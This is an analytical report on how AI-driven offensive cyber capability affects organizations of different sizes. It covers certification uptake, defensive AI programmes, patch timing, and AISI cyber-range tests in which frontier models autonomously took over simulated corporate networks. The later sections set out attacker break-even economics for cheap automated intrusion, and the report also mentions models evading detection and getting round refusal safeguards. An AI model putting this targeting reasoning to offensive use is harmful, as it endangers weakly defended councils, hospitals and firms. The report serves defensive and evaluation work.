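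The most informative comparison would be between firms that got a certificate only because a government contract required it and similar firms that never bid for such contracts. There are many firms in the first group, since 35% of certified organizations gave this requirement as their main reason for first applying. If their claims fell after certification relative to the second group's, selection would be a much less likely explanation. The benefit to customers is also uncertain. Of the 315 organizations that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

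The larger problem is that the scheme reaches few organizations. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organizations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. The 5 million must include many people who work alone, so that percentage understates the scheme's reach among employers. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* counts 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025, of which 70% went to organizations with fewer than 50 staff.

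Small firms are much less likely to be certified than larger ones. About 97% of British employers have fewer than 50 staff, and if every certificate had gone to a business with employees, about 2% of these small firms would have had one, compared with 26% of medium and large firms. Some certificates go to charities and public bodies, so the true shares are lower. DSIT's survey gives a higher figure for businesses overall, 5%, which would mean about 70,000 certified firms. That is nearly twice the number of certificates issued that year, so some respondents probably think their firm is certified when it isn't.

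Firms that have never sought a certificate may not realize that they need help. They rated their concern about a successful attack 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among certified organizations, yet the two groups were similarly confident in their understanding of security. Some certified organizations said the process had shown them weaknesses they had not known about, so firms that never go through it may remain unaware of their own.

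### Free services and public money

Free security services still need someone to act on the results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans the internet-facing systems of organizations that ask, and has said that these organizations typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. But they volunteered, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much they would have fixed anyway.

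Britain's closest equivalent for small organizations is Early Warning, a free NCSC service that warns them of possible attacks on their networks. The NCSC also offers the Cyber Action Toolkit, which breaks protection into small steps for sole traders and small organizations, according to ACCA's *NCSC cybersecurity update*. The toolkit suits a firm that lacks expertise more than one that lacks money. A ten-person charity can follow an instruction to switch on two-factor authentication, but a warning about suspicious traffic is of little use if nobody there knows how to respond.

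CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026) reports that the British government announced £90 million for cyber resilience in April 2026, mainly for small and medium-sized businesses. That is about £65 for each of the roughly 1,375,000 businesses with 1 to 49 employees, so it can pay for advice and shared services but not for staff. The government also launched a pledge under which large companies promise to require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains, though CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) describes the commitment more loosely, as a "risk-based approach" to requiring it. CyberSmart signed the pledge and would gain from higher demand for certificates.

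Pressure from someone a firm already deals with seems to work better than general advice. CyberSmart reports that 23% of those who responded to supply-chain campaigns registered with one of Britain's regional cyber resilience centres. But people who respond to a campaign are already interested, and registering doesn't by itself make a firm more secure.

American rural hospitals have had more direct help. Microsoft has funded about 430 outside assessments and provided free extended updates for some Windows 10 computers. The low scores in those assessments describe the hospitals at the start of the programme, so only a second assessment could show whether it worked. The free updates gave hospitals time to replace their old computers but did not pay for new ones. A hospital that could not afford new computers in 2025 may still be unable to afford them now that the free period has ended.

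The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the Center for Internet Security, is the main source of shared help for state and local bodies. It gives thousands of public organizations threat intelligence and help with incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Federal money paid for much of this until 2025, when CISA cut about $10 million of support in March and let its funding agreement with the Center end on September 30. MS-ISAC then moved to paid membership.

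A large county can probably absorb the fee, but a village with one part-time clerk is more likely to drop out and is also the least able to replace the service. The change may make the remaining members look better on average, because the weakest would no longer be counted.

### Who gets defensive AI

AI companies have begun to offer defenders their strongest models early or at a discount. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Starting with these well-resourced organizations was sensible, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, millions of small firms are rid of it once they update. But JPMorgan Chase could also use the model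 to search its own systems, an advantage that community banks outside the programme did not have.

OpenAI's offer targets weak organizations more directly. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, commits $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, training and technical support, which the company wants recipients to use within about six months. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software. These organizations have long lacked money, staff and time, as Axios notes in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

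With access to a model, weak organizations get only part of what they lack. If OpenAI divided the $1 billion among the roughly 90,000 American local governments, with nothing for banks, power companies or other countries, each would get about $11,000. It would arrive as software and training, and the governments would still need someone to use them. Nather's joke about a scanner that finds flaws you can't afford to fix applies here too, although these models can also write and test fixes. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and is running a pilot with MS-ISAC that gives hands-on help to an initial group of public bodies and water systems, but it hasn't yet published results.

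About 2,000 organizations already use Daybreak, including security companies, defence organizations and law enforcement. The utilities at a recent OpenAI meeting together served more than half the US population, so many were probably large. Small water companies may join later, but six months is a short time for a town that needs a council vote to try new software.

The discounts also differ between products. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue offers its general models for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialized models for tasks such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI gives every verified government body half off Blue but charges the standard price for Red. In tests of the August 2026 versions, the Red model answered 95% of requests for advanced security work and the Blue model answered 2%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.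 The lack of a discount on Red matters more to a state agency with its own security researchers than to a town clerk who needs to know which updates to install first.

A dental practice would never apply to either programme, but it could still benefit if its IT provider buys a product that includes one of these models. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners now do, and companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike can build the models into services they run for clients. Levy expects this kind of service to give a 200-person manufacturer protection that it could never have hired the staff to provide. He also expects organizations that already have good security to pull further ahead. His company, Sophos, sells such a service, so the first prediction needs more supporting evidence than the second.

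### Why defenders use agents more cautiously

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that a defender with the same AI as an attacker cannot use it in the same way. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an attempt to break in either works or fails, and a failure usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often has no such signal. For example, if no attack follows a new firewall rule, nobody can be sure that the rule prevented one.

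Defenders also act on live systems, so they can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) gives the examples of a patch that could cut off remote access for all staff and a firewall rule that could break part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence down. He recommends starting with safe tasks, such as summarizing threat intelligence, and judging other tasks by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

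By these criteria, the smallest firms may be able to automate more than hospitals. If an agent wrongly locks one of a small firm's ten laptops, the owner loses an afternoon. If it disconnects a hospital's image archive from the wards, doctors may have to postpone operations. The hospital therefore needs a skilled person to approve the action, and a rural hospital may have nobody available at night. A bank has equally critical systems but can pay for people to supervise the agents.

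Six weeks after Chismon's warning, the NCSC's annual review was more hopeful, predicting that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders because they own their systems, can watch and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency added that defenders will keep this advantage only with investment and disciplined use of AI, so its view is compatible with Chismon's argument. But its description fits a bank much better than a council that has no list of its devices or a hospital that needs the manufacturer's permission to alter a scanner, because neither fully controls the systems it owns.

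The government may be able to do some of the work centrally. It has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents, and £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for security flaws across the economy. An earlier trial on government networks, Project DROMOS, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Someone will still have to fix the flaws the new centre finds in a small organization's systems.

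### Fast and slow patchers

Software makers that use AI to find their own flaws release more fixes, and everyone else has to install them. In May 2026, Whitehouse told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all types of software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* linked the wave to restricted AI models that vendors had received before the public. By November, Horne was citing single updates that fixed hundreds of flaws, and more than a thousand fixes in one month for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

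A fix protects the people who install it, but releasing it can expose everyone else, because attackers can study what changed and work out what was wrong. Until then, there may be nobody outside the software company who knows about the flaw. Suppose this work once took attackers 20 days and AI reduces it to three. The table shows how long an organization would be exposed to each flaw.

| Time taken to install a fix | Days exposed if an attack takes 20 days to develop | Days exposed if it takes 3 days |
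|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days, the Cyber Essentials limit | 0 | 11 |
| 43 days, Verizon's median for known exploited flaws | 23 | 40 |
| Never | No end | No end |

An organization that installs fixes within two days benefits from every one, because each removes a flaw that an attacker might have found later. One that takes 43 days also benefits eventually, but for 40 of those days it has a flaw that attackers understand. A hundred such flaws a year would add up to 4,000 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately, and the work of installing so many fixes may push the delay beyond 43 days.

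Old systems fare worst. A maker may fix a flaw in its current software but leave it in a version it no longer supports, so attackers can learn from the fix about a weakness that owners of the old version cannot patch. A hospital with an old scanner can protect it only by keeping it separate from other systems.

However, small organizations can patch quickly. A design studio whose laptops and cloud services update automatically may get most fixes within days, without its staff ever hearing of a patch wave. A large company that tests each update on hundreds of business systems may take weeks. Testing is useful because a bad update can stop a factory, but each day of testing now carries more risk.

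So far, the danger to organizations that patch slowly is a well-founded prediction. When the NCSC published its review in November 2026, officials had seen the surge in fixes but no matching rise in exploitation.

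## Which real networks the AI test ranges resemble

Much of the evidence on what an autonomous agent can do inside a network comes from simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for three cyber ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Each is a single invented network. A model's success on one is evidence about a council or a hospital only if the real network has a similar layout and protections and the attacker starts from a similar position.

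### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's earlier tests included many capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticized such challenges as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. Small tests have also become too easy. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, although each would take a human expert eight hours or more.

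The Last Ones is a larger range that simulates an attack on a company network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, which the model has to reach through several other machines.

The design favours the attacker in four ways. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or get past a firewall. AISI planted a route from the starting point to the goal. The network has no defensive tools or active defenders. And the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

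In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 across the seven unsuccessful ones ((220 − 96) ÷ 7). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a real company, an attacker who got that far might already control enough machines to do serious damage, since a criminal encrypting files doesn't need to reach a particular database.

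A 30% success rate is also more dangerous if nobody is watching, because the attacker may be able to retry. Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). In a company with active defenders, the first failed attempt might lead them to lock the account and end the attack.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, so a higher cap would probably have raised its score.

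Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, such as the equipment that runs a water plant. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure isn't evidence that industrial equipment is hard for AI to attack. The newer version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access.

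### Zero Energy

By November 2026 AISI had a much harder network ready, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as "threat-modelled", which means its designers worked out how someone might attack it and planned its defences accordingly. It has no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design.

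The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main protections. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system for accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and gave it no further instructions.

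| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news reports compared passing a test with building it when they set this time against the five months AISI spent building the range. Nobody has published how long a human team would need to pass the test.

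AISI reports that, besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that the institute had expected the range to last much longer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

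Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving the range every time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all twelve runs used the same network. If that network has one weakness that suits these models, they could succeed every time and still fail against a different network built to the same standard.

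### What made Zero Energy easier than intended

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and first break into the outward-facing machines. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach internal services directly. They still had no login credentials, but AISI concluded that they effectively began with a foothold. The results therefore apply to an organization that an attacker has already partly entered, perhaps through a stolen password, and do not show how often the models could get in from outside.

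No people or AI systems watched for attacks or responded to them in the test ranges. Going by the median times in the table, a GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would end shortly before 9:30 the next morning, and a GPT-6 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end on Sunday afternoon. An organization whose IT staff work office hours could miss either attack, while a bank's night team would have many hours to notice something odd. But AISI didn't test whether the models could evade such a team.

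Some of the network's protections were weaker than those of a well-run company. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, which protects stored sign-in secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The updates on the machines also dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, so the network was at least ten weeks behind. That would breach the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials if suppliers released any serious fixes in that time. A well-maintained small firm would have had more recent updates than Zero Energy.

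The models also ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A criminal using the public version would therefore have a harder time than AISI did, though one who got around the safeguards could use the models' full capabilities.

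Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could have done more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them.

### What "hardened" means in two tests

In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's report three months later that the same model had beaten a hardened network in every completed run.

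The two organizations tested different things. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has a model attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success can require a zero-day, a flaw the product's maker doesn't yet know about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device.

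| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and are not very accurate, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Its score of zero on the elite challenges is still informative, because those challenges are real products and the model failed to reach the goal in all of them.

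A single well-protected product can be harder to break than a network of many products. A phone maker can spend years removing flaws from one design. A company network joins dozens of products from different makers, and an attacker can look for weaknesses in how administrators connected them. GPT-6 Astra could therefore fail against the best-protected products and still take over a carefully designed network. The foothold in Zero Energy, the missing Windows protections and the old updates may also explain some of the difference.

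OpenAI's definition of its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", separates the two abilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Irregular's results bear mainly on the first ability, and Zero Energy on the second. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical level.

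Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection and found almost no progress. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of these evasion tasks on average, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had improved at nearly everything else. This is a reason to expect active defenders to noticeably hinder AI attackers. But success rates on small, separate tasks don't measure how often a security team would catch the model during a 15-hour attack.

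### Which organizations are the nearest match

AISI's first ranges probably don't resemble a micro firm's network, even though AISI describes them as small and weakly defended. The match proposed here is an inference from the ranges' designs and from surveys of real organizations, and AISI has not made it.

A five-person design studio might have five laptops, cloud email and cloud storage, with no internal database behind a series of other machines. Someone who steals a password can open the studio's files immediately, without the many steps through a network that The Last Ones measures. The studio may be easy to rob, but its safety depends mostly on its sign-in settings, which the ranges barely test because the models start with access.

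In a dental practice with a server and a handful of computers, an intruder might need two or three steps to get from the reception computer to the patient records. An agent that can complete 32 steps could presumably complete three, so the range results don't suggest the practice is safe. But the hard part of this attack is getting into the network in the first place.

Medium-sized firms, councils, school districts and small hospitals resemble the ranges more closely. Each may have tens or hundreds of machines, some holding much more valuable data than others. A council might keep its tax records on one server, its housing records on another and its backups on a third, with permissions set by successive administrators. An intruder with a clerk's account has to work out which machines give access to which others, and the ranges measure this kind of work. Some of these organizations are larger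 than any range, such as the 90-bed hospital in Oregon that had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers.

Most of these organizations have some defensive tools, while The Last Ones has none. Nearly all British state schools and most firms have malware protection, which makes them more like Zero Energy, a range with automated protection but nobody to act on what it finds. Their loose access controls are closer to those of The Last Ones. Most of the rural American hospitals that outside firms assessed failed to separate administrator accounts adequately, whereas Zero Energy gives those accounts their own workstation.

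A typical council or medium firm therefore seems to lie between the two ranges. Because GPT-6.2 Astra beat the stricter range every time, it could probably take over many of these weaker networks if it had a foothold and no safeguards stopped it. This assumes that other features of real networks, such as their size and disorder, wouldn't make them much harder for an agent.

Whether a network is monitored matters at least as much as its size. Most small hospitals in the CHIME survey reported round-the-clock security teams, and most medium British firms have an outside security provider, though not all providers monitor their clients at night. A 60-person firm with a monitoring service is a poor match for any of the three ranges.

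The table shows which organizations tend to share each feature of the ranges. Its entries are judgments, and all of them have exceptions.

| Feature of the range | Range with this feature | Micro firm that uses cloud services | Medium firm, council, school district or small hospital | Large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several machines between the foothold and the goal | All three | Rare | Usual | Usual, on a far larger scale |
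| An easy internal route to the goal | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, by design | Little need for one | Common but not certain | Less common |
| No security tools | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Uncommon | Rare | Practically unknown |
| Automated protection with nobody watching | Zero Energy | Common | Common, especially at night | Rare |
| Strict separation of administrator accounts | Zero Energy | Few accounts to separate | Uncommon | Common, though often uneven |
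| No old or forgotten systems | Zero Energy | Common in new firms | Rare | Rare |
| No cloud services | Zero Energy | Never, by definition | Rare | Rare |

### Who is as well secured as Zero Energy

None of the main surveys measures whether an organization has a design as careful as Zero Energy's, but results on less demanding measures suggest that few do. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 57% of medium firms and 70% of large ones had a formal cyber security strategy, a document that is much easier to produce than three separately administered networks. In Britain's central government, even critical systems fell short on several basic controls.

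Operators of essential services also cannot be expected to reach this standard alone. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which reports on a test attack against an American critical infrastructure organization, argues that relying on owners and operators to have sophisticated defence skills "creates undue risk". The agency wants software makers to do more of the work, for example by eliminating default passwords, which is a far more basic measure than anything that distinguishes Zero Energy.

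Large banks, defence contractors and major technology companies are the most likely to have comparable protections. They also tend to have active defenders, which makes them safer than the range in that respect. But a bank's carefully designed core may sit beside old systems from banks it has bought, and an attacker can start from the weakest part.

Zero Energy therefore combines features that rarely occur together. An organization that can pay experts to design such a network can normally pay people to watch it, and AISI acknowledges that few organizations of any size run everything on their own premises. The closest real match might be a young research company that invested heavily in its network but has no staff watching it. The result is useful mainly as a comparison, because careful design and automated tools did not stop these models once they had a foothold, and most organizations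 have less of both.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For a council, the risk changed when models beat The Last Ones. For an organization that had relied on good design without monitoring, it changed when models beat Zero Energy. There is less direct evidence for a bank with a night security team, because no published AISI range includes such a team.

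### How many medium firms lack two controls

Medium firms are among the nearest matches, so it would be useful to know how many of them have several weaknesses at once. DSIT's main report gives the share that has each control, but those shares aren't enough to work out how many firms lack several controls.

They do limit how many firms can lack two controls at once. If a share *a* of firms lacks one control and a share *b* lacks another, the share that lacks both must lie between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). On DSIT's figures, 21 of every 100 medium firms lack two-factor authentication and 44 have no policy of installing security updates within 14 days. At most 21 can lack both, if every firm without two-factor authentication also lacks the update policy. Possibly none do, because 21 and 44 add up to only 65, so the two groups need not overlap.

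Britain has about 42,500 firms with 50 or more staff, according to official counts. Most of these are medium firms, so the table uses an assumed total of 35,000 medium firms, along with DSIT's finding that 20% of medium firms neither use security monitoring tools nor monitor their users.

| Controls that the firm lacks | Lowest possible number | Number if the gaps are unrelated | Highest possible number |
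|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication and a 14-day update policy | 0 | 3,200 (9%) | 7,350 (21%) |
| Monitoring and a 14-day update policy | 0 | 3,100 (9%) | 7,000 (20%) |
| Two-factor authentication and monitoring | 0 | 1,500 (4%) | 7,000 (20%) |
| All three | 0 | 650 (2%) | 7,000 (20%) |

The true numbers are probably above the middle column, because a firm that neglects one control is more likely to neglect another. Perhaps between 3,200 and 7,350 medium firms lack both two-factor authentication and an update policy. Sampling error widens this range, because the survey included 296 medium firms and each share could be off by about five or six percentage points.

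None of these is a count of firms that an AI could break into, and the true count could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a firm without a written policy may still have computers that update themselves every night, and a firm without monitoring tools may never face an attacker who gets inside its network. It could be higher because a firm with all three controls could still fall. Zero Energy had more protections than most medium firms, and the models beat it. A firm can also have two-factor authentication on its email but not on the old remote-access account that an attacker finds.

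The same arithmetic gives a much larger figure for micro firms. About 57% of them lack two-factor authentication. If 67% have no update policy, as estimated earlier for all firms with fewer than 50 staff, then at least 24% lack both (0.57 + 0.67 − 1), or more than 270,000 firms. But many of these firms have no internal network for an agent to cross, so a count of missing controls is a poor guide to which networks resemble the ranges.

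DSIT could replace these limits with an exact figure by counting the firms that gave both answers. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* would be another good source, since all the businesses it samples are medium or large. Even an exact figure would only describe what firms reported, and it would take a technical test to show whether the gaps formed a usable route through the network.

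### Planted routes and extra ways in

Results from The Last Ones could overstate the danger, because AISI made sure there was a way through and a real network may not have one. If only half of all councils had a usable internal route, a model that always found such routes would still fail against the other half.

This criticism of The Last Ones is fair, and the results from Zero Energy only partly address it. The models found a route through a network where nobody had planted one, but the setup error helped them, and one network can't show how common such routes are. Verizon's maps of account permissions give some idea, since they revealed an easy path to a key administrator account or system in only 16% of organizations. An agent capable of original research might find harder paths in the rest.

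Larger organizations are also more likely to have a route, just as they are more likely to have at least one unpatched machine. The effect is weaker if an organization sets up all its machines from the same template, because it then tends to configure them all correctly or all incorrectly.

The opposite objection is that the ranges understate the danger because real networks have many more ways in, such as employees who open attachments, cloud accounts nobody has closed, suppliers with remote access, and old systems that can no longer be patched. Zero Energy has none of these. A hospital with 580 vulnerable medical devices, the average in Claroty's data, gives an intruder far more to try.

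The same disorder can slow an attacker down. A real network is full of machines that give an attacker no further access, software that behaves strangely and records that are out of date. An agent might spend hours on a server that somebody switches off halfway through the attack, or crash an old system and prompt a staff member to investigate. As Thesis9 notes, Zero Energy's smaller size therefore gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

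The range results don't show which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between organizations. More ways in should matter most where nobody is monitoring the network, because an agent can try them one after another. Active defenders get another chance to catch the agent with each extra attempt.

### What a representative range would need

AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, which will show whether getting in or moving around is harder. After its April tests, the institute also said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

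A range that represented a council would also have to be worse organized than Zero Energy. Its builders could start from a real council's equipment list and copy the old tax system, the shared administrator password and the three accounts left by former employees. They would also need to include cloud sign-in and simulated staff who send emails, open files and sometimes make mistakes. Without simulated staff, the defender's task is unrealistically easy, because any activity on the network must be the attacker's.

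The defenders should match the organization too. A range for a bank needs a security team on duty at all hours, while one for a small town might have a single IT worker who checks the alerts between 9 and 5 and is often busy with other work. Running the same model against the same network with each kind of defender would show how much the defenders hinder it. AISI could also end a run when the model sets off an alarm that a person would have acted on, so that noisy attacks no longer count as successes.

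The number of networks matters more than the number of runs. If a model beat 12 different networks, each copied from a randomly chosen council, researchers could be fairly confident that it would beat at least 78% of council networks from the same starting point. Some of the copies should contain no known route, since a test that always has a solution can't measure how often real networks lack one. Building the copies would be expensive if each took five months, as Zero Energy did, but copying an ordinary council's network needs much less design work.

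Tests on real networks, with the owners' permission, would avoid many of these problems. AISI said in April that it would track how AI-assisted tests of this kind perform. Such tests are riskier, because an agent that crashes a hospital's image archive delays real patients' care. The owner may also restrict the agent to safer parts of the network, and the organizations that agree to take part are likely to be better run than those that don't reply.

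## How cheap automated attacks change which targets are worth attacking

An AI agent that can take over a local council's network endangers the council only if someone uses it against that council. Criminals who want money have little reason to attack an organization if breaking in would cost more than they would make. This has protected many organizations with weak security, but it protects fewer of them as attacks become cheaper.

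### The break-even calculation

Suppose a criminal tries to extort money from a series of similar firms. Whether this pays depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- *V*, the average sum the criminal collects after a success, counting victims who refuse to pay as zero;
- *c*, the cost of each attempt, whether or not it works;
- *m*, the cost of the labour that turns access into money, such as negotiating with the victim and laundering the payment.

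The criminal spends *c* on every attempt, but spends *m* and collects *V* only if the attempt succeeds. An attempt is therefore profitable on average when *p*(*V* − *m*) > *c*, or *V* > *m* + *c*/*p*. The table assumes a 30% success rate (*p*) and $1,000 of labour per success (*m*).

| Cost per attempt | Cost of attempts per success | Smallest average payment that makes attacks worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
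| $2,000 | $6,667 | $7,667 |
| $168 | $560 | $1,560 |
| $0.70 | $2 | $1,002 |

These numbers are illustrative. The $2,000 and the $1,000 are invented. The $168 is GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, where the model effectively began with a foothold, so a real attacker would also have to pay to get in. The $0.70 comes from *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a prototype that uses a language model to run a ransomware attack. That figure covers only the model's 23,000 tokens.

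Cutting the cost of breaking in from $2,000 to $168 makes it worth attacking firms that would pay only a fifth as much. Cutting it further to $0.70 changes much less, because nearly all the remaining cost is the labour of collecting the money. If that labour cost $10,000 per victim, the first cut would lower the smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile by only 37%, from $16,667 to $10,560. The effect of cheap AI therefore depends on whether criminals spend more on breaking in or on collecting the money.

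### Why most weak targets escaped harm

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, explained in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) why most people never experience most attacks. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. Attacks that need effort for each victim can reach far fewer people. In Herley's example, a spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At about $7.25 per person, the same sum would pay for individual effort on only 386 people.

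An attacker who works on one person at a time has to choose people worth much more than average. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible, since fewer than 2% of Americans had above-average wealth, but the attacker has to ignore almost everyone else. The attacker also has to recognize a valuable target from the outside. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported that finding out whether a system holds anything easy to sell takes time and effort, which reduces the profit.

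Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, started from a related puzzle. Most people ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year. Security experts often say that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. This is true when one determined attacker pursues one victim, but a mass attacker uses the same method on a crowd and doesn't know in advance who is vulnerable to it. In simplified notation, the method pays only if

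(1 − *s*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ > *C*(*N*)

where *s* is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, *p*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* falls for the method, *G*ᵢ is the gain from that person, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking all *N* people. If enough people resist a method, it loses money and criminals abandon it. The few people who would have fallen for it then escape too.

A bad security habit can be safe if few people have it and it is hard to exploit automatically. Florêncio and Herley give the example of using a dog's name as a bank password. They suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million people. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money.

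Their argument is about individual internet users and attackers who want money. It applies to organizations only by analogy, and it excludes attacks motivated by revenge or curiosity, as well as state-backed espionage. But it suggests why a council with a serious flaw in an unusual system could go unharmed for years.

### What changes when an agent can adapt to each target

Both papers assume that tailoring an attack to one target takes a lot of work. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would remove this constraint. Attackers had been able to either put a lot of work into one valuable target or use the same crude attack on millions. A model that can read a victim's files and adjust its approach might let them tailor attacks to millions of targets.

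Automated attacks undermine the protection that careless people got from other people being careful. An agent that fails to guess a password can look for an unpatched server, and then for an old remote-access account. Each organization therefore has to worry again about its own weakest point, even if no other organization shares it.

Automated attacks also make little-used software less safe. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Carlini and colleagues asked a model to look for flaws in 200 little-used Chrome extensions, for $270 in total. It flagged 54 extensions, of which 19 had real flaws, and three of those flaws were severe. That is $90 per severe flaw, which the researchers still considered too expensive for criminals. The model also couldn't build a working attack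 from what it found. Models have improved a lot since then, and GPT-6 Astra has found new flaws in far better-tested products. A planning system that only forty councils use may therefore now be worth attacking, although previously nobody would have bothered to study it.

Cheap attempts also make it less important to choose targets well. To break even, an attacker needs a success rate of *c*/(*V* − *m*), where *c* is the cost per attempt, *V* is the average payment from a victim, and *m* is the labour cost per successful attack. If *V* is $5,000 and *m* is $1,000, the attacker needs to succeed half the time at $2,000 per attempt, but only about one time in 24 at $168.

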